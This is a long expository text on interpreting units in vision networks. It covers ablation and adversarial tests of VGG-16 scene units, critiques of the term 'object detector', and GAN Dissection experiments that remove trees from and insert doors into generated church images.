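| all 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| all but the 4 most damaging | 64.0% | not given |
| all but the 20 most damaging | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| only the 20 most damaging | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The intact network's accuracy is 31.4 points above chance. Removing 20 units, about 4% of the layer, lowered it by 27.9 points, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.7.

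The balanced percentages can be converted into approximate counts of recognised ski resorts by assuming that the network labels a photograph a ski resort when that class gets the highest of the 365 scores. The network will then wrongly accept very few other photographs, so nearly all of the drop must come from ski resorts that it misses. On this assumption, the intact network recognises about 63 of the 100 held-out ski resorts. That number falls to about 28 without the four units whose removal does the most damage, and to about 7 without the top 20.

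General damage to the network cannot explain this, because accuracy over all classes fell by only 0.7 percentage points. That is still about 256 fewer correct answers on the 36,500 held-out photographs. At most 100 of those answers can be for ski resorts, so the network also uses these 20 units to recognize other classes.

Bau and colleagues repeated the experiment for each of the 365 classes, ranking the units each time by how much their removal reduced accuracy for that class. Removing a class's top 20 units left its balanced accuracy at 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by an average of only 3.6%. The classes must share many of their top units, because the 365 lists of 20 have 7,300 entries and there are only 512 units, so each unit appears on about 14 lists on average.

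### Necessity and sufficiency

Removing a set of units tests whether the set is necessary for recognising the class, and keeping only that set tests whether it is sufficient. A set can pass just one of these tests. If a layer held two groups of units that could each support the class alone, both groups would be sufficient, but neither would be necessary, because the other could replace it. A set of snow units might be necessary for recognising ski resorts but not sufficient. The 20 units for "ski resort" came close to passing both tests.

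Both results depend on the rest of the network. The 20 units compute their maps from the output of the 12 earlier convolutional layers, which stayed intact. The units are sufficient in the sense that their maps, out of 512, carry enough information for the later layers to recognise the class, and necessary in the sense that this network, as trained, fails without them. Bau and colleagues note that studies of network compression have removed many units and recovered overall accuracy by retraining, so a retrained network might well learn to recognise ski resorts from the remaining 492.

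The 77.7% figure also slightly overstates the result for sufficiency. Places365 has separate classes for ski slopes, snowfields and snowy mountains. If the reduced network mistook all 300 photographs in those classes for ski resorts, balanced accuracy would fall by only 0.4 of a point, because there are 36,400 photographs that aren't ski resorts. The 20 units are clearly enough to separate ski resorts from kitchens and beaches, but balanced accuracy barely depends on whether they can make the harder distinction between a ski resort and a snowfield.

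Removing the least important units can improve accuracy on a single class, probably because some of those units support rival classes. Without them, the rival classes are less likely to outscore "ski resort".

### Reading the labels after the ranking

Bau and colleagues measured how much damage removing each unit caused and ranked the units by it, without using the concept labels. They then looked up the labels network dissection had assigned. The four units whose removal did the most damage for "ski resort" are labeled "snow", "mountain", "house" and "tree".

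The four labels match the class strikingly well. They might not have, because the same layer also has units labelled "bed", "bookcase" and "swimming pool", and any of these near the top of the list would have been hard to explain. Unlike "waterfall", none of the four labels is the name of the class itself.

Still, as with the bed unit, whether the labels match the class is a judgement of plausibility. The paper does not report predicting which labels would rank highest before the units were ranked. Conv5_3 also has units labelled "person", "fence", "railing" and "building", and a reader would probably have accepted those as typical of ski resorts too. A stricter test would show people the top four labels for a class without its name and ask them to pick the class from several candidates. The four labels also cover only part of the effect, since removing the other 16 units lowered accuracy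 by a further 10.5 points. The paper's argument does not use those units' labels.

Bau and colleagues also report that the most important units mostly correlate positively with their classes, meaning they are more active on photographs of the class than on others. This is consistent with the labels, since a unit that is active on ski resorts could plausibly be contributing evidence of snow. If a unit mattered because it was inactive on them, its importance would need a different explanation.

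Bau and colleagues also looked across all classes, counting for each unit how many classes it ranks among the four most damaging to remove. Units with high counts match their concepts best, as measured by IoU, and units that are important to one class or none match worse. A natural explanation is that concepts such as trees help to recognise many kinds of scene, while a unit that serves a single class can respond to any mixture of features that distinguishes that class, whether or not people have a word for it. Zhou and colleagues drew a similar inference in 2018.

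The way IoU is calculated may produce part of this pattern. Every unit is active on 1% of pixels. An object that appears in only one of the 365 classes, and fills a third of every photograph there, covers about 0.09% of all pixels, so even a unit that covered it completely could not score above 0.09. If the object filled a third of every photograph in ten classes, the limit would be 0.91. Units for widely shared objects can therefore score higher without being any better at finding them. Comparing units only with others whose concepts cover a similar area would show how much of the pattern remains.

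### An adversarial attack on the same units

An adversarial attack makes a network misclassify a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for people to notice. Bau and colleagues used Carlini and Wagner's method, which searches for a small change that makes the network choose a particular wrong class. They altered a photograph of a ski resort that VGG-16 had classified correctly, and the network then classified it as a bedroom.

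The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees responded less to the altered picture than to the original. The four units most important for "bedroom" include units for beds, people's heads and sofas, and these responded more to the altered picture, in places where it shows none of those things. Across 1,000 attacked images with various target classes, the units whose peak activation changed most were those that ablation had identified as most important for the original and target classes.

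This agreement gives the ranking some independent support, because the attack changes only the photograph, not the units directly. It is not very surprising, though. A successful attack must change the class scores, which in this network depend entirely on conv5_3, so it has to shift units in that layer. The easiest units to use are those with the most influence on the two classes.

The attack is ambiguous evidence about the labels. The unit may be a bed detector that the attack fooled, or, since the altered picture contains no bed, it may respond to a pattern that usually accompanies beds and that people do not notice. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, a philosophical review of the evidence, Freiesleben (2023) takes adversarial examples as a sign that networks learn both human concepts and other reliable features that people do not use, such as fine textures.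 A unit's label, however, can only come from a list of human concepts.

### Does an "airplane" unit detect airplanes?

Researchers often call such units object detectors. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) established the term for scene classifiers in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They argued that a network that learns to classify scenes will discover the objects in them on its own.

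The best-documented example in VGG-16 is unit 150, the airplane unit. The training classes include "airfield", "airport terminal", "hangar", "landing deck" and "runway", but no class called "airplane", and photographs in those five classes do not always show one. The unit's IoU of 9.0% is better than it looks. If airplanes filled a fifth of every photograph in those five classes and appeared nowhere else, they would cover only 0.27% of all pixels, and even a perfect unit could not score above 27%.

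The test on ImageNet is more informative. The unit's balanced accuracy of 85.6% there means that something about airplanes clearly activates it.

However, a unit can have high balanced accuracy and still raise many false alarms. Only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes, so a hypothetical test with 100 images per class would have 200 airplane images and 99,800 others. If the unit correctly classifies 85.6% of each group, it finds 171 airplanes but also raises 14,371 false alarms, so only about 1% of the images it flags show an airplane. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more airplanes.

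Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) center their critique on the same weakness in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, which compares several measures of selectivity on the same units. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. For one unit in a fully connected layer, 59 of the 60 images that activated it most were monarch butterflies, which made it look like an excellent monarch detector. But those 59 were less than 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the set, and 72 monarchs did not activate the unit at all.

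Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold that best separated each unit's preferred class from the rest. They scored the separation by informedness, which is the share of the class above the threshold plus the share of other images below it, minus 1. This is balanced accuracy on a different scale, so the airplane unit's 85.6% corresponds to an informedness of 0.71. The best unit in AlexNet, again for monarchs, reached 0.91. They report that over 99% of the images above its threshold were not monarchs. Their own image counts imply a maximum of about 98%, which is still nearly all of them. They do not call this unit a detector, although its informedness is higher than the airplane unit's.

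Gale and colleagues also tested units from conv5_3 of a VGG-16 trained on Places365, the same layer that Bau and colleagues studied. Network dissection had labelled seven of its units "bus", with IoU scores from 0.04 to 0.15. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of them in the three bus classes, and looked at the 100 images that activated each unit most.

| IoU for "bus" | Buses among the top 100 images | Mean activation, buses | Mean activation, other images |
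|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 53 | 157.6 | 15.2 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 131.9 | 16.1 |
| 0.08 | 24 | 101.7 | 17.5 |
| 0.07 | 19 | 75.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.06 | 12 | 62.8 | 9.1 |
| 0.04 | 12 | 59.3 | 8.1 |
| 0.04 | 8 | 54.0 | 5.9 |

Gale and colleagues conclude from such figures that the units have some sensitivity to buses but give too many false positives to count as bus detectors. The figures also support the labels, because 100 randomly chosen images would contain 0.3 of a bus on average. The weakest of the seven units had more than 20 times that many in its top 100 images, and the best had more than 170 times as many. In this layer, units with higher IoU also had more buses among their top images, so a label near the 0.04 cut-off deserves much less trust than one at 0.15. IoU was a less reliable guide in GoogLeNet, another classifier. In its ImageNet-trained version, the unit with the highest IoU for "bus"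 had no buses in its top 100 images.

The test is somewhat too strict because ImageNet labels each photograph with only one main object. A street scene with a bus in the background may therefore count as a false alarm. Network dissection instead matches a unit to the image regions that show the object, whatever else the image contains. Some of the false alarms, though probably not most, may be buses that the ImageNet labels leave out.

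In a separate experiment, Gale and colleagues generated images that strongly activate a unit and asked people whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of people answered yes for only 4.3% of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, compared with 59.3% of the output units, each of which is trained to recognize one category. Raters in 2017 accepted 71% of the automatic labels for the same layer, but they answered a different question. Those labels included textures and materials, which Gale and colleagues told people to ignore, and the 2017 raters saw patches of real photographs.

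Gale and colleagues say that how selective a detector has to be is partly a matter of terminology. A strict definition would require a unit to respond to every member of a category and to nothing else. A looser one would require some threshold at which the unit has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. With the threshold set to include its top 100 images, the best bus unit has 53 hits and 47 false alarms, but it misses 247 buses.

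The critics are right that "detector" is too strong a word. A reader who learns that a network contains an airplane detector will assume that a photograph probably shows an airplane when the unit is active, and on a varied set of photographs this may be false nearly every time. "Airplane unit" is a weaker label, meaning only that airplanes activate the unit much more strongly than most other things do.

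A poor detector can still be useful to the network, because later layers combine many units. Suppose three units were each as accurate as the airplane unit in the invented test and made their mistakes independently. About 30% of the images that activated all three would show an airplane, compared with 1% for one unit alone. Real units in the same layer probably share many of their mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, but the example shows how 20 imperfect units could be enough to recognise a ski resort.

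### Does the network use what the label names?

Freiesleben raises a different objection, which would apply even to a unit with no false alarms. He proposes two conditions for part of a network to represent a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or manipulating it must remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. Network dissection tests only the first condition, and he considers even that evidence weak. He notes that the cut-off is only 0.04, that the best example units in the 2017 paper reach an IoU of only about 0.30, and that up to 37 units in a ResNet match "airplane".

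He also finds the 2018 single-unit ablations unconvincing, because removing a unit usually had only a modest effect on any class. From this he infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably reduce the network's ability to detect airplanes only slightly. The 2020 experiments, which he does not discuss, make that inference doubtful. Removing 20 units reduced accuracy on the average class almost to chance, so removing a set of units can have a large effect even if removing each one alone has a small effect. The experiments do not refute his prediction, however, because Bau and colleagues chose each set for its effect on a scene class, whereas his example concerns all the units that share one label.

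The ablations show that the network uses the labelled units. A unit with zero outgoing weight, like the one in the toy network, could never rank among those whose removal most damages recognition of a class. Bau and colleagues conclude that the units' object detection is "not spurious" and that the network breaks the recognition of a scene into simpler parts. The experiments support the claim that the network relies mainly on a small set of units for each class. The further claim that the parts are snow, mountains, houses and trees still depends on the labels.

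Gale and colleagues accept the 2018 result that removing selective units tends to hurt the matching categories most, but they think the units respond to unknown features that are only weakly correlated with the object. The loss of accuracy cannot rule this out, just as it could not distinguish trees from leafy texture. It also does not reduce the number of false alarms.

A more informative test would sort the ski resort photographs by whether they show snow, which the segmenter already marks. One could then remove the snow unit and compare the loss of accuracy on photographs with snow to the loss on those without it. If the unit contributes evidence of snow, nearly all the loss should occur on the photographs with snow. This test would come close to meeting Freiesleben's second condition, because it would examine the role of the concept as well as that of the unit.

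In his doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, Bau (2021) is more cautious than the 2020 paper about what ablating units in a classifier can prove. His example is unit 208 of conv5_3, which network dissection labels as the top part of a person. Bau describes it more narrowly as a unit for people wearing hats, since it responds only weakly to people without them. Removing it hurts classification of "baseball field" and "construction site". This fits the narrower description better, because people appear in many scenes, while caps and helmets are typical of these two.

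Even so, Bau calls such evidence "circumstantial", because nobody can check directly what the classifier no longer detects. He gives this as his reason for turning to generators.

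## Removing tree units from a church generator

A generator produces images, so anyone can check whether switching off its tree units makes trees disappear. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues ran this test on a Progressive GAN that generates outdoor church scenes, and in 2020 they repeated it with a simpler way of choosing the units. Switching off the units shrank the trees but left the churches in place. The same method erased people from generated conference rooms but could not get rid of the tables and chairs.

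### Counting the trees that disappear

The church generator learned from 1.26 million photographs of church exteriors, with no information about which objects they show. The test of its tree units has five steps.

1. Feed a random vector z into the generator and stop at layer4, where the future image consists of 512 maps of 8 × 8 positions.
2. Set the maps of the chosen units to zero and leave the other maps alone.
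3. Run the remaining layers to render the image.
4. Run the segmenter on the image and count the tree pixels.
5. Compare this count with the count for the image that the same z gives without the ablation.

One position in layer4 corresponds to a block of about 32 × 32 pixels in the finished image. A unit there can affect where a tree stands and how large it is, but only later layers form the bark and leaves.

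Layer4 seems a sensible place to intervene, based on network dissection of a similar generator for living rooms. In that generator's first layer, only two of the 512 units matched any concept, and both matched the upper part of the ceiling. In layer4, 86 units matched whole objects and 149 matched parts. In layer10, only 27 of the 128 units matched an object or part, and Bau and colleagues describe the later layers as dominated by materials, edges and colours.

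In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues ranked the layer4 units by their IoU with trees and removed them in larger and larger sets. Trees became fewer and smaller as more units were removed. Removing the top 20 units, about 4% of the layer, reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 random images.

This is a better test of labels than the ski resort experiment, in which the researchers looked up the labels only after ranking the units. Here they used the labels to choose which units to remove, and removing them could have had no effect on trees. Because each larger set contained the smaller ones, the growing effect also shows that the first few units did not account for all of it.

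Removing the tree units left nearly half of the tree area in place. Either other units in layer4 also carry information about trees, or the later layers add trees where they fit the surroundings.

The buildings serve as a control for general damage to the images. Bau and colleagues report that the buildings stayed unchanged and the images looked about as realistic as before, but they give no pixel count for buildings. Such a count would be hard to interpret because new stretches of wall appeared where trees had stood, so successfully removing trees should increase the count. Their account of the tree experiment also gives no result for removing 20 random units. In a separate experiment on generated bedrooms, removing that many random units made no noticeable difference to how realistic the images looked.

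### The average causal effect

The 53.3% figure measures only what happens when the units are off. For *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues wanted a single number that also covers what happens when they are on, and they adopted the average causal effect from the statistics of cause and effect. For a set of units U and a concept c, it is

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)]$$

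As before, $x_i$ and $x_a$ are the images after insertion and after ablation at positions P. The output $s_c$ measures how much of the concept the segmenter detects there, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many random vectors z and many choices of P.

Bau and colleagues divide $s_c$ by its average in unaltered images, because common objects would otherwise show larger effects than rare ones simply by filling more of the image.

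In an invented example, trees normally cover 20% of the pixels, but they cover 50% when a certain set of units is forced on and 8% when those units are off. The difference between on and off is 42 percentage points, and dividing it by the normal 20 gives an average causal effect of 2.1. Insertion contributes (50 − 20) / 20 = 1.5, and ablation contributes (20 − 8) / 20 = 0.6. The ablation part is the share of tree pixels removed, which was 0.533 in the real result for 20 tree units.

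Units can have a high average causal effect even if the generator does not need them to draw trees. In this example, a set of units that added just as many trees when forced on, but removed none when switched off, would still score 1.5. The papers' separate ablation results help here because they give the share of an object's pixels that disappears when units are switched off.

### Searching for a set of units

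Bau and colleagues mostly intervened on sets of units, possibly because dissection can match many units to the same concept. In layer4 of the living room generator, 65 of the 512 units matched sofas. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short account of the same work, shows a tree unit in the church generator, number 157, with an IoU of 0.32. The project's website describes another unit in the same layer, number 365, as one that draws trees. If two units promote trees at the same place, switching off one may leave enough signal for the tree to remain.

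Bau acknowledges in his thesis that looking for one concept in one unit is a simplification. Neuroscientists once seriously considered the idea that single neurons represent single things, but most now favour distributed codes, in which many neurons together represent each thing. In his generator experiments, Bau found small sets of units that control an object, a result that falls between these two views.

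Finding the best set by trying every possibility is out of the question. There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512. Bau and colleagues made the problem manageable by allowing partial interventions. They gave every unit u its own degree of intervention, $\alpha_u$, between 0 and 1. If r is the unit's normal activation and k is the high value used for insertion, the two altered activations are

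- partly ablated: (1 − α) r
- partly inserted: α k + (1 − α) r

With α = 0, the unit keeps its normal activation under both ablation and insertion. With α = 1, it is fully off when ablated and fully on when inserted. For a unit with r = 2, k = 6 and α = 0.25, the ablated activation is 1.5 and the inserted activation is 3. The gap between the two is always αk, regardless of r, so raising α widens the contrast the segmenter has to detect.

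Because α can change by tiny amounts, ordinary gradient descent can adjust all 512 values together. The search minimises

$$-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2$$

The first term rewards a large average causal effect. The second penalizes the length of the vector α, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Without the penalty, the search would change any unit that increased the effect even slightly.

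The starting values come from network dissection:

$$\alpha_u = \frac{\text{IoU of unit } u \text{ with the concept}}{\text{highest IoU of any unit with the concept}}$$

If the best tree unit has an IoU of 0.32, it starts at 1, and a unit with an IoU of 0.08 starts at 0.25. Each step of the search generates some images, intervenes at single positions of the layer4 map, measures the effect on the concept and adjusts the values. It then sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.

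The choice of positions matters for rare objects such as doors. Most positions in a church scene lie in sky, grass or trees, where no door will appear whatever values the door units take, so testing them gives the search no information. Bau and colleagues therefore drew half of the positions from places where the object was present and could be removed. They drew the other half from places where the object was absent but would appear if all 512 units took their insertion values. When they later measured ablations, they switched the units off over the whole map.

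Finally, they kept the 20 largest values of α and set the rest to zero. The penalty alone would not have produced such a short list, because it limits the total amount of intervention without forcing it into a few units. For example, α has a length of 1 with either one unit at full strength or four units at half strength. Fixing the number at 20 also made different objects and generators comparable, though it complicates cases where an object does not disappear.

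### Ranking by overlap and ranking by effect

We can pick 20 tree units by how well each unit's map matches trees or by how strongly each unit affects trees, as estimated in the search. Bau and colleagues compared the two methods in the church generator by removing increasingly large sets of units picked by each. Removing the units ranked highest in the search had a stronger effect on trees.

A gap in this direction is expected, since the search optimises for effect and the IoU ranking does not. The labels may still be correct. A unit can match trees well and contribute little, like the inert unit A in the toy network. The 20 best matches can also be an inefficient set to remove even if they all draw trees. Several may have the same effect, while a unit that shapes only treetops may be left out because it overlaps less with whole trees. Removing that unit would erase something that remains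 when the others are removed. The search can take such combinations into account because it changes all the units together, whereas IoU scores each unit on its own.

Inaccurate labels are unlikely to be the main reason for the gap. In the living room generator, Bau and colleagues asked people to describe the image patches that most strongly activated each of the 512 units in layer4. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. Dissection had also given a confident label to 154 of these units, and most raters judged 149 of those labels accurate. In one of the few failures, people called a unit a sofa unit after seeing its 20 strongest images, while dissection, which used 1,000 images, called it a ceiling unit because most of its activity fell on ceilings. Removing that unit might therefore do little to remove sofas.

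The IoU ranking is more useful for testing labels, although removing its units has a smaller effect on trees. The optimised set came from a direct search for units that control trees, so its strong effect shows that the generator contains a small group of such units, but not that an observer could have found them from the labels. Removing the IoU set erased 53.3% of the tree pixels. A tree label is therefore informative about what a group of units does, even if it is not the best guide to which units have the largest effect.

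The optimised ranking also partly depends on the labels, because the search starts from IoU. Gradient descent makes small changes and can settle near its starting point, which gives well-matched units an advantage. Starting all 512 units at the same value would give a cleaner comparison. If the units labelled "tree" still ranked highest, the result would confirm the labels independently.

### The walls behind the trees

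In some images, a tree had hidden part of a church. After the ablation, the generator filled that area with walls and windows. Bau and colleagues argue that the generator must have computed more detail than it needed for the original image. They say this "strongly suggests" a structured statistical model of the scene, not just a summary of visible pixel patterns.

Part of this argument is secure. The ablation changed 20 units in layer4 and left the activations of the other 492 unchanged, so those activations and the fixed weights of the later layers were already enough to determine the new wall. The result is also evidence against the idea that the generator replays memorised photographs, since a photograph of a tree in front of a church has no pixels for the wall behind it. On the project's website, Bau and colleagues contrast memorising images with composing them from known objects, and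 they claim evidence only for "some aspects of composition", a claim the tree experiment supports well.

This result gives much less support to the idea that layer4 already represented the hidden part of the wall. Eleven convolutional layers follow layer4, and all but the last mix information from neighbouring positions. These layers could extend the visible wall into the gap once the tree signal is gone. Photo editing software does something similar when it fills a hole in a flat picture without any record of what was behind the deleted object. Training would also favour this behaviour, because stone next to more stone usually looks realistic.

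Two measurements could distinguish these explanations. The first is whether units for walls and windows are active at the tree's positions before the ablation. They should be active if layer4 already represents the hidden wall, but could be inactive if the later layers fill the gap. The second is whether altering the visible wall around the tree changes what appears in its place, as it should if the later layers fill the gap. Bau and colleagues report neither. Their evidence consists of example images, which can't be compared with a correct answer because a generated church has no real wall behind its trees.

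The word "structured" can also mean more than one thing. A generator that fills gaps with plausible walls is structured in the sense that it has learned a regularity about churches and handles trees separately enough from buildings for one to disappear without the other. It would be structured in a stronger sense if it modeled the scene as objects at different depths, with the wall continuing behind the tree, but we can't tell from the images alone that it does.

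### Tables and chairs that stay

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues also tried to remove five kinds of object from a generator of conference rooms. For each kind, they used the search to choose 20 of the 512 units, switched them off in 1,000 random images and measured the share of the object's pixels that disappeared. They then removed windows from generators of churches, living rooms, kitchens and bedrooms.

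| Object and scene | How they chose the 20 units | Result of switching them off |
|---|---|---|
| Trees, churches | highest IoU | 53.3% of tree pixels gone |
| People, curtains and windows, conference rooms | search for effect | most of the pixels gone |
| Tables and chairs, conference rooms | search for effect | smaller and sparser, rarely gone |
| Windows, bedrooms | search for effect | about as hard to remove as tables and chairs |

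Trees were removed less completely than people were. The researchers chose the units differently in the two cases, so the table cannot show whether trees are harder to remove or whether a better choice of units would have removed more of them.

The failures with tables and chairs are harder to dismiss, because these units were the most effective ones the search could find. The failures would also have been hard to predict from the labels. In Bau and colleagues' examples for conference rooms, a table unit has an IoU of 0.30 and a unit for the lower half of people has an IoU of 0.21. The table unit matches its concept better, yet people disappear and tables do not. These are single examples, and large objects can reach higher IoU scores than small ones, but they are a reason not to treat IoU as a measure of control.

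Tables shrank when the units were off, so the units contribute to drawing them and the table label is not wrong. The ablation does refute a stronger claim that a reader might infer from the label, that these units determine whether a table appears at all.

Ablating the units sometimes made windows smaller or fewer, and sometimes replaced them with similar-looking objects such as paintings. A measure based on window pixels counts such a replacement as a successful removal. These replacements suggest that the ablated units help make a rectangle on the wall a window, while other parts of the generator determine that something rectangular belongs there.

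Bau and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of removing an object depends on how much the generator has learned to vary whether the object appears. They argue that a conference room has to have chairs, so the generator has no way of leaving them out. Building codes require bedrooms to have windows, and they think the generator has learned this pattern too. People and curtains are optional in a conference room, so the generator needs some internal means of including or omitting them, which an experimenter can also use.

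In information-theoretic terms, specifying whether an object is present takes 1 bit per image if it appears in half of the training photographs, but only about 0.08 bits on average if it appears in 99% of them. A generator therefore has little to encode about the presence of an object that is nearly always there, but it still has to encode how many chairs there are and where they stand. This would fit the finding that ablation can make chairs smaller and sparser without eliminating them.

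The explanation is plausible, but Bau and colleagues offered it as a hypothesis and reported no test of it. They did not even give the share of training photographs that contain each object. The argument from building codes is also weaker than it seems, because the codes apply to rooms, while the generator learned from photographs, and a photograph of a bedroom can leave out the window.

The limit of 20 units could produce the same results, because 20 units may be a larger share of the units that draw one object than of those that draw another. If tables depended on 60 units and people on only 20, the same ablation would erase people but only shrink tables, however much choice the generator had learned. Such numbers are realistic, since the living room generator has 65 sofa units. Raising the limit to 40 or 80 would be an easy check. If tables then disappeared while the rest of the room survived,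 the original ablation failed because it removed too few units. *On the Units of GANs* comes close to this explanation when it describes tables and chairs as objects without a "simple causal encoding", though that phrase does little to explain the failure.

The later layers might also restore what the ablation removes. If they can fill the space left by a tree with wall, they may fill the space left by a chair with another chair, since a gap in a row of seats would look odd. The same process could then explain why trees can be removed cleanly, why chairs can't, and why a painting sometimes replaces a window.

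This possibility is compatible with the authors' hypothesis, because later layers could most safely add an object by default if it appears in almost every training photograph. Switching off table units in several successive layers at once would help show whether later layers restore the tables. If the tables then vanished, the later layers had probably been putting them back.

The comparison of windows across scenes is the best evidence for the hypothesis. The concept and the segmenter are the same for conference rooms and bedrooms, so most of the difference must come from the generators and the photographs they were trained on. A direct test would be to train two bedroom generators on sets of photographs that differ only in how many show a window, for example half for the first generator and nearly all for the second. If the hypothesis is right, switching off 20 window units should remove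 a far larger share of the windows from the first generator's images than from the second's.

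## Inserting door units into generated churches

Insertion, the converse of ablation, tests whether an object appears when its units are forced on where it is absent. Bau and colleagues forced on 20 door units at a single position in the church generator from which they had removed trees. This often added a door to a building but almost never to a tree or the sky. The label "door" therefore predicts the units' effect only in some places.

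### The same change at every position

For each insertion, the experimenter picks one of the 64 positions in the 8 × 8 maps of layer4 and overwrites the 20 door units there with fixed high values. This changes 20 of the layer's 32,768 activations (512 units at 64 positions). The segmenter then counts the door pixels that the original image did not have. In 2020, Bau and colleagues did this at every position in 10,000 images, for a total of 640,000 insertions.

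They had already published a version of the experiment in *GAN Dissection*, with different choices at almost every step.

| | *GAN Dissection* | 2020 study |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of the 20 units | search for a large average causal effect | highest IoU with doors |
| Value forced on each unit | mean activation where doors are present | the unit's own top-1% level |
| Positions | random sample | all 64 in each image |
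| Measure | average causal effect, by object at the position | new door pixels, by object at the position |

As with the tree units, choosing door units by IoU tests the labels better than searching for units that add doors, because that search guarantees some success.

### How high to set the units

*GAN Dissection* sets the forced value to a weighted mean of the unit's activation at positions where doors are present. Each position corresponds to a block of pixels that a door may only partly fill, so its weight is the share of the block that the door covers. If a unit's activation is 8 where a door covers half the block and 2 where a door covers a tenth, the plain mean is 5, but the weighted mean is (0.5 × 8 + 0.1 × 2) / 0.6 = 7, which is closer to the unit's activation where a door fills the block.

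The top-1% level used in 2020 is set without regard to doors, so whether it exceeds a typical door value depends on how common doors are. For a unit that is always more active on doors than anywhere else, the level would be below its activation on every real door if doors occupied 0.5% of positions. If doors occupied 10%, the unit would exceed that level on only a tenth of them, so the inserted activation would be higher than the unit's activation on most real doors.

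An inserted value that is too low can make a working unit seem to have no effect, and one that is too high can distort the image. Both published values lie within the range each unit reaches in ordinary images, but those images may never combine high activations in door units with a patch of sky. This problem applies to insertion tests in general. Insertion also replaces the old activation instead of adding to it, so setting a unit to its mean door value lowers its activation wherever it was already higher.

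The choice of activation value matters most when no door appears, because a higher value might have produced one. Each of the two versions of the experiment used only one value per unit, but both gave the same pattern across contexts, which is somewhat reassuring. Raising the value step by step at the same positions would show whether the sky needs more activation than a wall to produce a door or never produces one.

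### Doors on walls but not in the sky

In both versions, doors appeared easily on buildings, especially where there was already a window. In *GAN Dissection*, they also appeared easily where brick was visible. Insertions on trees and in the sky almost always failed. *GAN Dissection* describes inserting a door in those places as impossible, while the 2020 study, which made 640,000 insertions, describes it as "nearly impossible".

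The new doors also matched their buildings. *GAN Dissection* shows five examples, in which the doors differ in size, orientation, material and style. On the project's website, Bau and colleagues contrast a heavy door in a big stone wall, facing left, with a small curtain door in a little hut, facing right. The experimenter forced the same 20 values each time, so these differences must come from the activations that the experimenter did not set.

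Averaging over all positions would have hidden the contrast between places, much as overall accuracy hid the damage to single scene classes.

The segmenter could exaggerate the contrast because it might miss a door-shaped patch in the sky. It was trained on real scenes, where doors do not appear in the sky, and Bau and colleagues warn that it can perform poorly on images unlike its training photographs. Such errors are unlikely to explain the whole result, because no new door is visible to the eye in their example of an insertion on a tree.

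A larger gap is that the published experiment compares locations but doesn't compare different sets of units. A strong disturbance in a wall might produce a dark rectangle that the segmenter counts as a door, whichever units caused it. Activating 20 window units or 20 random units in the same walls would show how much of the effect is specific to units labelled "door".

### Tracing the change through later layers

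To investigate why some insertions have no visible effect, Bau and colleagues followed them through the rest of the generator. They forced on the 20 door units from their search at a sample of single positions in layer4 and measured how much the maps in each later layer changed. Because some units are normally much more active than others, they scaled the changes:

$$\text{relative change of a unit} = \frac{\text{change in its activation}}{\text{its mean absolute activation}}$$

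The researchers divided the change in each unit's activation by that unit's average activation, so a change of 0.1 counts as 0.2 in a unit that averages 0.5 but as 0.02 in a unit that averages 5. They then averaged these relative changes over each layer.

The small change at layer4 grew as it passed through the network and peaked at layer12. At layer14, the last before the layer that produces the image's colours, the change was larger for insertions near buildings than near trees or sky.

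Part of this result was inevitable, because only one layer separates layer14 from the image, so an insertion that visibly alters the image must also alter layer14. The more useful finding is that the difference arises after layer4, where the forced values were identical everywhere. The door units were probably less active in the sky before the insertion, so the initial change at layer4 may even have been larger there. The measurement also doesn't depend on the segmenter, so the failures in the sky are less likely to be only failures to recognise doors.

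The peak does not show that layer12 determines whether a door appears. Better evidence would be the layer at which insertions with a visible result begin to differ from those without one. Bau and colleagues plot the two groups separately but comment only on the peak. The measure also records the size of a change, not its content, so a large change at layer12 may not be a door.

Bau and colleagues conclude that later layers can "veto" a door that doesn't fit its context. The word suggests that something in the network suppresses the door signal, but a missing ingredient would have the same effect. Two invented units in a later layer illustrate the difference:

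- needs support: output = max(0, door + wall − 1.5)
- suppresses: output = max(0, door − 2 × sky)

With the door signal set to 1, both units are active on a wall (wall = 1, sky = 0), with outputs of 0.5 and 1, and inactive in the sky (wall = 0, sky = 1). Only the second formula includes a term that suppresses doors. Switching off the sky units during the insertion would tell the two apart, since the second unit would then become active and the first, which needs support, would stay inactive.

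Bau and colleagues ended their paper by asking why a door cannot go in the sky and how the later layers suppress the signal, but they could not answer either question. The tracing experiment doesn't yet establish that the later layers suppress the signal.

### What a door unit contributes

The results support the label "door units" only in the weak sense that forcing the units on can cause a door to appear. If the units simply drew doors, the same activation should produce much the same door everywhere, including in the sky. Instead, the doors inserted on buildings varied, and insertions elsewhere failed.

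The units could instead supply a signal for a door, which later layers turn into a particular door where the surroundings allow it. This explains why identical values give a different door on each building, why nothing appears on trees, and why the difference between places arises after layer4. Bau and colleagues take a similar view, calling an insertion a "request" for a door.

However, a more modest explanation for some of the new door pixels is that the units strengthen something door-like that is already there. In one example in *GAN Dissection*, the insertion enlarged an existing door. The good results over windows also fit this explanation, since a window is already a framed opening in a wall. Counting new door pixels cannot separate the two explanations, because a door that grows from 300 pixels to 500 adds as many as a new door of 200.

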